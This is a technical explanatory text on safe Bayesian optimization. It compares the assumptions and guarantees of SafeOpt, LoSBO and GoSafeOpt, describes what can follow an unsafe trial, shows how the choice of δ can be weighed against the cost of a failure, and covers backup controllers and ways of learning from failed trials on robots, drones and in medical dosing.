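Domain knowledge can sometimes certify safety without a norm, kernel or slope limit. Suppose a clinician knows that raising a dose never makes a treatment safer. If the true value at one dose is safe, every lower dose is also safe, however irregular the curve is. With a noise limit of E, a reading y at dose s therefore certifies all doses up to s if y − E ≥ h. An unsafe dose likewise rules out every higher one.

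Moving to a higher dose still requires an assumption beyond monotonicity. If a reading of 0.9 at dose 0.30 comes with a noise bound E = 0.1, a Lipschitz constant L = 2 and a safety threshold h = 0.5, LoSBO's rule certifies doses from 0.15 to 0.45. Monotonicity extends the lower end to zero but leaves the upper end at 0.45. Monotonicity mainly helps by ruling out an unsafe gap between two safe doses, so the search can't get trapped below a better region the way it does in the running example.

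The benefit is larger when the user adjusts another setting along with the dose. In spinal cord stimulation, the dose could be the strength of the current and the other setting the electrode pattern. If zero current is harmless with every pattern, the clinician has a safe seed for each one. An unsafe region may separate two patterns at full current, but the search can lower the current to zero, switch patterns and raise the current again in small steps.

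Many systems don't behave this way. A balancing pendulum falls if its controller's gains are too low and shakes if they are too high. A blood pressure drug can lower the pressure too much, but too small a dose can leave it dangerously high. With limits on both sides, a safe dose no longer proves that lower doses are safe. Safe trials can reveal some cases where the assumption is false. If errors are at most E in either direction, a safety reading at a higher dose that is more than 2E above the reading at a lower dose disproves it.

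### Assumptions and evidence compared

| Method | What the user must supply or assume | Guarantee | Hardware evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-β-SafeOpt | Norm bound, slope limit, sub-Gaussian noise | Whole run, with probability 1 − δ | None in the 2024 study |
| LoSBO | Slope limit and noise limit | Every trial, with certainty if both limits hold | None in the 2024 study |
| Norm estimated during the search | Random functions whose norms resemble the true one | Whole run, with probability (1 − ν)(1 − δ) and confidence 1 − κ | Real inverted pendulum |
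| Simulated noise | Norm and a noise distribution | Stated for the whole run, but the noise risk applies to each round | None; simulated robot arm |
| Function-based uncertainty | Distribution of plausible functions and of noise | Each trial separately, with probability 1 − ν and confidence 1 − κ | Real Furuta pendulum, 20 trials, no violation |
| Online conformal calibration | Safety feedback after each trial and, if it is noisy, a limit on the noise | Share of unsafe trials at most r | None; simulations and film ratings |
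| Counterfactual comparison | Comparable past data on the usual option | Share of trials worse than that option, beyond the tolerance, at most r | None; simulations and film ratings |
| Monotonicity | Safety never improves as the dose rises | Every dose below a proven safe one is safe | Depends on the method used to raise the dose |

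## What follows an unsafe trial

A safe search can still run an unsafe trial, either because an assumption was false or because the guarantee allows a run to fail with probability up to δ. SafeOpt's theorem limits how often a run contains any violations, but not how many it contains, how large they are or whether they stop. With δ = 1% and 50 trials per run, the theorem would still hold if one run in a hundred had violations in all 49 trials after the first, which is always at a seed assumed to be safe.

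### Why one violation can lead to others

In the original SafeOpt, lower bounds never fall and no setting leaves the safe set, so a wrong certificate is permanent. In the earlier outlier example, a reading 0.25 too high at gain 0.60 raised the lower bound there to about 0.72, which certified gains up to 0.71. On a grid with steps of 0.01, six of these gains are unsafe.

The algorithm favours uncertain settings, so it may soon try a gain of 0.71. Suppose the trial returns the true value there, 0.44. The gain stays in the safe set because it was certified using the bound at 0.60, which the new reading cannot lower.

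The rule for choosing trials gives some protection against repeating an unsafe one. After this reading, the upper bound at 0.71 is about 0.54. A true value that high would certify 0.72 as safe, so 0.71 is still a possible expander and the algorithm may try it again. A second reading of 0.44 would lower the upper bound to about 0.51, which is too low to certify anything new. The rule would then no longer select 0.71, but it could still select the other five unsafe gains.

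This protection can fail when safety and performance are separate functions. For example, an aggressive controller may track its target very well while exceeding a limit on angular velocity. The version of SafeOpt for which Berkenkamp and colleagues prove convergence selects possible maximizers by performance alone, and its safety bounds never fall. If such a controller were wrongly certified as safe, it could remain a candidate despite repeated bad safety readings, and the algorithm could recommend it at the end.

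Sui and colleagues ran their tests on film ratings and rat data twice, first ending each run at its first unsafe choice and then letting runs continue for all 300 trials. SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe film recommendations, even when runs continued. But the histograms pool choices from many runs, so they can't show whether a run with one unsafe choice was likely to have more.

### A warning sign in the intervals

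If an old and a new confidence interval for the same setting don't overlap, they can't both contain the true value. SafeOpt already computes the intersection of these intervals, so the user only has to check whether it is empty.

In the example, the first reading at gain 0.60 was 0.84, and the true value is 0.59. Suppose three more trials there each return 0.59. The average is now about 0.65, and with β = 2 the new interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.70. The stored lower bound is 0.72, so the old and new intervals do not overlap.

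The 2015 algorithm has no step for this case. A typical program stores the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound, which would now be 0.72 and 0.70, giving an interval width of −0.02. A rule that selects the widest interval would never test a gain of 0.60 again, although the lower bound of 0.72 would still certify gains up to 0.71. The program should instead stop and report the contradiction.

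The check doesn't show which interval is wrong, and the machine may also have changed between the trials. An overlap doesn't prove that the intervals are right either. If the search had never repeated the trial at 0.60, the contradiction might not have appeared.

LoSBO permits a similar check. If its slope limit L and noise limit E are correct, two readings y and y′ at settings x and x′ must satisfy

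|y − y′| ≤ 2E + L|x − x′|

With a noise limit of E = 0.1, two readings at the same setting can differ by at most 0.2. The readings of 0.84 and 0.59 differ by 0.25, so the first repeat proves that the limit is too low.

### Which versions can withdraw a setting

Two methods described earlier, TVSafeOpt and the practical version of SafeOpt that Berkenkamp and colleagues used on their drones, recalculate their safe sets and can remove a setting from them. The drone version always keeps the seeds, even after bad readings.

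Fiedler and colleagues define the safe set in both Real-β-SafeOpt and LoSBO as the old set plus any newly certified settings, so neither algorithm can withdraw a setting. This makes no difference to LoSBO if its two limits are correct, but a single reading with an error larger than E can add unsafe settings that remain in the set for the rest of the run.

Recomputing the bounds corrects the model near the violation, but it doesn't correct a wrong length scale or norm bound. The same mistake can certify another unsafe setting elsewhere, so the user also has to ask how likely it is that the model is wrong. Suppose an engineer thought before the run that there was a 5% chance of a serious error in the model. If a wrong model produces a violation in 30% of runs and a correct one in 1%, then after a violation the probability that the model is wrong is

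0.05 × 0.30 / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 61%

After one confirmed violation, the engineer should suspect the model more than bad luck. A sensible response is to stop the search, shorten the length scale or raise the norm bound, and recompute all the certificates from the data. The seeds also need rechecking if the violation may have damaged the machine.

### Choosing δ by what can be undone

Some violations only waste a trial. An operator stops the machine, resets it and continues. Others cause wear, which may be invisible after one trial but adds up over many. A crash can destroy equipment that the owner can pay to replace, but an injury to a patient may be permanent.

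Fiedler and colleagues make a similar distinction for robots. They consider a few crashes acceptable if a crash means only an unsuccessful run, because bolder exploration can lead to a better controller. They recommend SafeOpt and related algorithms for cases where any violation has severe consequences. In *GoSafeOpt*, Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) describe δ as a way to set the designer's "appetite for unsafe evaluations".

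The right value of δ depends on how harmful a failure is compared with the burden of running extra trials. With the 2017 formula and the same inputs as before, cutting δ from 1% to one in a million raises the multiplier from 5.6 to 7.3. The number of trials needed to reach a given precision grows with the square of the multiplier, so a search that took 30 trials would take about 51.

The table assumes that each trial costs €20 and that an unsafe run causes one failure. All the costs are illustrative. Each total is the cost of the trials plus the probability of an unsafe run times the cost of the failure.

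| Consequence | Cost of the failure | Expected total, δ = 1% | Expected total, δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aborted trial | €100 | €601 | €1,020 |
| Worn part | €1,000 | €610 | €1,020 |
| Broken robot arm | €50,000 | €1,100 | €1,020 |
| Serious injury | €5,000,000 | €50,600 | €1,025 |

The stricter δ is worth its extra €420 in trials only if a failure costs more than about €42,000. Someone whose failures would only abort trials would waste money on it, and may prefer a failure budget. If a failure could injure someone, the calculation shows how much the choice of δ matters, but a hospital would normally set a maximum acceptable risk instead of weighing injuries against the cost of trials.

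Damage from wear depends on how many violations occur and how large they are, which δ does not measure. If an unsafe run wore out ten parts instead of one, the expected total for δ = 1% would rise from €610 to €700. A limit on the total shortfall suits wear better.

The table also assumes that the model is right. Suppose there is a further 2% chance that a wrong norm bound or length scale leads to a violation, whatever the value of δ. The probability of an unsafe run is then about 3% with the looser δ and 2% with the stricter one, and the expected total for the injury falls only from about €150,000 to €101,000. Reducing δ further would hardly lower this total, so the user would do better to spend money on checking the assumptions or on a second safeguard.

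### Violations on real machines

Wischnewski (2023), in *Robust and data-driven control for autonomous racing*, describes an algorithm that adjusts the acceleration limits in a driverless racing car's trajectory planner to minimize lap time, while monitoring safety measures such as the car's sideways deviation from its planned path. According to Stenger and colleagues, the team that introduced the algorithm in 2019 reported safety violations and traced them to wrongly chosen GP parameters.

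The team tested the algorithm in simulation and on a full-size car. Stenger and colleagues mention the violations in a single sentence, without saying where they occurred, which limit was crossed or whether anything broke. The case is therefore evidence that wrong GP parameters cause violations in racing applications, but it doesn't show how severe the consequences are.

These parameters are hard to choose for racing. Wischnewski explains that tyre forces are highly nonlinear and depend on wear and temperature, and detailed tyre models tend to fit only the situations they were built for. A length scale that suits moderate driving may be too long near the limit of the tyres' grip.

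The drone crash described earlier happened for a different reason. Berkenkamp and colleagues had judged safety by tracking error alone. They ended the run after the crash, so they never learned how far the search would have gone. The other hardware violations described so far, in the study of a paraplegic patient and the tuning of an electric motor, were milder.

The researchers blamed the unsafe trials of the racing car and the drone on the model or the choice of safety measure, not on unlucky measurements. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that δ may describe only a small part of the practical risk.

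Published reports of violations seem to be rare. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 hardware studies, 16 of which used safe exploration, but in their discussion of safe exploration methods they name only the racing study as having reported any violations. Violations may be uncommon, or researchers may tend not to publish them.

Violation counts can also leave out the preparation. Before their robot experiments, Sukhija and colleagues used a simulator to find a range for the GP parameters and the multiplier, then fine-tuned the remaining parameters through controlled experiments on the hardware. They describe those experiments as safe, but other teams' preliminary tests may not be. A new user can't judge the risk of the whole process from a study that counts violations only from the start of the optimization.

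### Switching to a backup controller

An engineer can also watch the machine during a trial and intervene before it crosses the limit. Dominik Baumann and colleagues brought this approach to safe Bayesian optimization in 2021 with GoSafe. When a trial of an uncertified setting nears the limit, GoSafe switches to a backup controller it has already learned. But it has to explore the machine's possible states, such as its positions and speeds, on a coarse grid. Sukhija and colleagues say this becomes impractical when more than about three numbers describe the state. They developed GoSafeOpt to remove that restriction.

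GoSafeOpt alternates between two stages. The local stage works like SafeOpt but also records every state the machine passes through during a safe trial. If a controller took the machine safely from one of these states to the end of the trial, it should do so again from the same state, no matter how the machine got there. A single trial can therefore supply hundreds of states, each with a backup controller.

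When the local stage has nothing left to learn or certify, the global stage tries the most uncertain setting outside the safe set. At each check, the machine is in some state u. The trial may continue only if at least one recorded state u_b, with its controller setting x_b, satisfies

lower(x_b) − L_u(|u − u_b| + Ξ) ≥ h

Here lower(x_b) is the lower confidence bound on the safety value of x_b, and L_u limits how much the outcome can worsen when the backup starts from a slightly different state. Ξ is the farthest the state can move before the next check. If no recorded state passes the test, the algorithm switches to the backup with the largest remaining margin, lower(x_b) − L_u|u − u_b|.

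Suppose a robot arm must not touch a wall. The safety value is the arm's smallest distance from the wall during a trial, and the safety threshold h is 0. One backup controller has a lower bound of 6 cm on this value. The arm can move 1 cm between checks, and each centimeter between a recorded position and the point where the backup starts reduces the final clearance by at most 1 cm. If only positions matter, the trial can continue while the arm is within 5 cm of a recorded position. At 5.5 cm, the test gives 6 − (5.5 + 1) = −0.5 cm, which is below h, so the algorithm switches to the backup. The backup should still keep the arm at least 6 − 5.5 = 0.5 cm from the wall.

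The switch comes early enough because of Ξ. At the previous check, at least one backup had enough margin to cover the arm's movement until the next check, so that backup still works when the switch happens, even though the arm has moved closer to the wall.

### What the backup needs

GoSafeOpt's safety theorem guarantees that all trials are safe with probability at least 1 − δ, including those that switch controllers partway through. It relies on much the same assumptions as SafeOpt, plus requirements on the machine. The recorded state must include everything that affects what happens next. If it omits a motor's temperature, for example, a backup controller that worked on a cold motor may fail on a hot one.

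The user also has to know Ξ. Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that Ξ can be hard to estimate, and they suggest using controlled experiments with the seed, a simulator or a physical model. If the state measurements are noisy, the algorithm needs a larger Ξ, and the theorem's guarantee has an additional probability of failure.

The safety value must come from the worst moment of the trial, such as the smallest distance from a wall, and can't be a total over the trial. Suppose a trial may use at most 100 joules, and the uncertified controller has used 70 when a backup takes over. The backup normally uses 60 joules for a whole trial and might need 50 to finish this one. The trial would then use 120 joules, even though it was within the limit at the switch and the backup alone would have stayed within it.

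The backup relies on the same lower bounds as the optimizer, and in GoSafeOpt these bounds never decrease. If a wrong norm bound makes lower(x_b) too high, the algorithm may certify unsafe settings and switch to the backup too late. An emergency stop with its own sensor doesn't share this weakness, but stopping isn't always safe. A drone falls if its motors switch off, whereas a backup controller can keep it in the air.

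GoSafeOpt checks the state only in the global stage. In the local stage, it relies on the certificates and has no procedure for interrupting a trial. An engineer could add the same check there as a second safeguard, but it would also interrupt some safe trials that reach unfamiliar states.

### Reaching separate safe regions

The backup lets the search cross a gap that SafeOpt can't. In the running example, the local stage would stop near gain 0.62. The most uncertain gain would then be 1.00, the farthest from all earlier trials. If a trial there finished without switching to the backup, the algorithm would add 1.00 to its safe set and begin a new local search around it. The search would have found the best gain in the whole range, although no series of safe steps from the seed could certify it.

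If the algorithm tried 0.70 instead, the backup should take over before the machine crossed the limit. The algorithm would then add 0.70 to a list of failed settings, along with the state that triggered the switch. It would not update the GP with the result, because two different controllers had produced it. After learning new backups, the algorithm rechecks the list and removes any setting whose recorded state would no longer trigger a switch.

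A good controller can also end up on this list, because if it moves the machine safely through states far from any recorded one, the test fails and the algorithm interrupts it. The optimality theorem therefore covers the best safe setting only if the search can find a starting point from which it can reach that setting in safe steps.

Sukhija and colleagues first tested GoSafeOpt on a simulated Franka robot arm with seven joints. In one task, the arm had to reach a target position, and the algorithms tuned two parameters that controlled the trade-off between accuracy and effort. A grid search, which would have been too dangerous on the real robot, found two separate safe regions. SafeOpt stayed in the region containing its seed and hardly improved on the seed's performance. GoSafeOpt found the other region, and its best result was within 0.007 of the best value on the grid.

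In this task, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, compared with 100% of SafeOpt's. Over 20 runs of 200 trials, about four GoSafeOpt trials were unsafe. All of them occurred in the local stage, where no backup was active. Sukhija and colleagues expect SafeOpt would have behaved similarly if it had started in the second region.

In a second simulated task, the arm had to follow a path. GoSafeOpt had no violations in 20 runs, while an ordinary constrained method performed similarly but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials.

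On the real arm, the algorithm tuned the arm's stiffness in three directions while the arm followed a path near a wall. The computer measured the state 250 times per second and ran the backup test 100 times per second. In one trial, the arm moved towards the wall until the algorithm switched controllers and steered it away. There were no violations in three runs of 50 trials each. The final controller was stiffer along the path than the manufacturer's and followed it more accurately. SafeOptSwarm, a version of SafeOpt for tuning more parameters, also had no violations but found a worse controller.

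If the trials were independent, zero violations in 150 trials are consistent with a risk of up to about 2% per trial, at 95% confidence. The hardware test is therefore better evidence that the switch can work on a fast robot than that it almost never fails. A switch also cannot prevent harm that happens before the next check, such as pain from the first pulse of a stimulation pattern.

### Learning from a failed trial

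If the algorithm discards an aborted trial that returned no performance value, the GP's uncertainty about that setting stays the same, and the algorithm may try it again. Stenger and colleagues review several ways to use the failure as data.

The simplest response is a fixed penalty, which means recording a very low score for the failed setting. The size of the penalty matters because the GP spreads its effect to nearby settings. If a trial at gain 0.70 in the running example fails and is scored −2, a GP with a length scale of 0.20 and no other data predicts about −1.55 at gain 0.80, where the true value is 0.60. The upper value, two standard deviations above the prediction, is only −0.93, so an ordinary search would probably avoid this good region. If the failed trial were scored 0.40 instead, the prediction at 0.80 would be 0.31 and the upper value 0.93.

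Another option is to score the trial using the measurements from before the crash. These are real data, but the score has to account for the shorter trial. If the score is based on total tracking error over five seconds, a drone that crashes after two may appear to have done well because it had less time to accumulate error.

David Stenger and Dirk Abel proposed adding a virtual data point, an invented measurement based on a pessimistic GP prediction. If the GP predicted 0.45 at the failed setting with a standard deviation of 0.15, a value two standard deviations lower would be 0.15. This keeps the invented score on a similar scale to the real ones and makes a sudden drop in the model less likely. The method also works with many other forms of Bayesian optimization without changing the formula that picks the next trial.

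In a safe search, the user would have to modify this method by placing the virtual point below the threshold h. Under the rule that uses only the GP's lower bound, the algorithm may try a setting outside the seed set only if μₙ(x) − β σₙ(x) is at least h. If a trial there fails and the virtual point uses the same multiplier, the point's value will also be at least h, so the failed setting would be recorded as safe.

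Labeling each trial only as a success or a crash avoids having to invent a performance score for the crashes. The algorithm fits a second model, called a classifier, to these labels to estimate the probability of a crash at untried settings. The classifier has its own parameters to choose, and it provides little information about where crashes begin until some have happened. Newer GP models combine the labels with ordinary performance measurements, so a successful trial also shows how good the setting was. These models require changes to the formula for choosing trials if the original problem had no constraints.

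These methods help only if the algorithm detects the failure. Some unstable trials finish and return an extremely bad score instead of an error. One method identifies such scores with a statistical model that allows for occasional outliers. In a safe search, the user should investigate an extremely low safety reading before treating it as noise, because it may be the only record of a violation.
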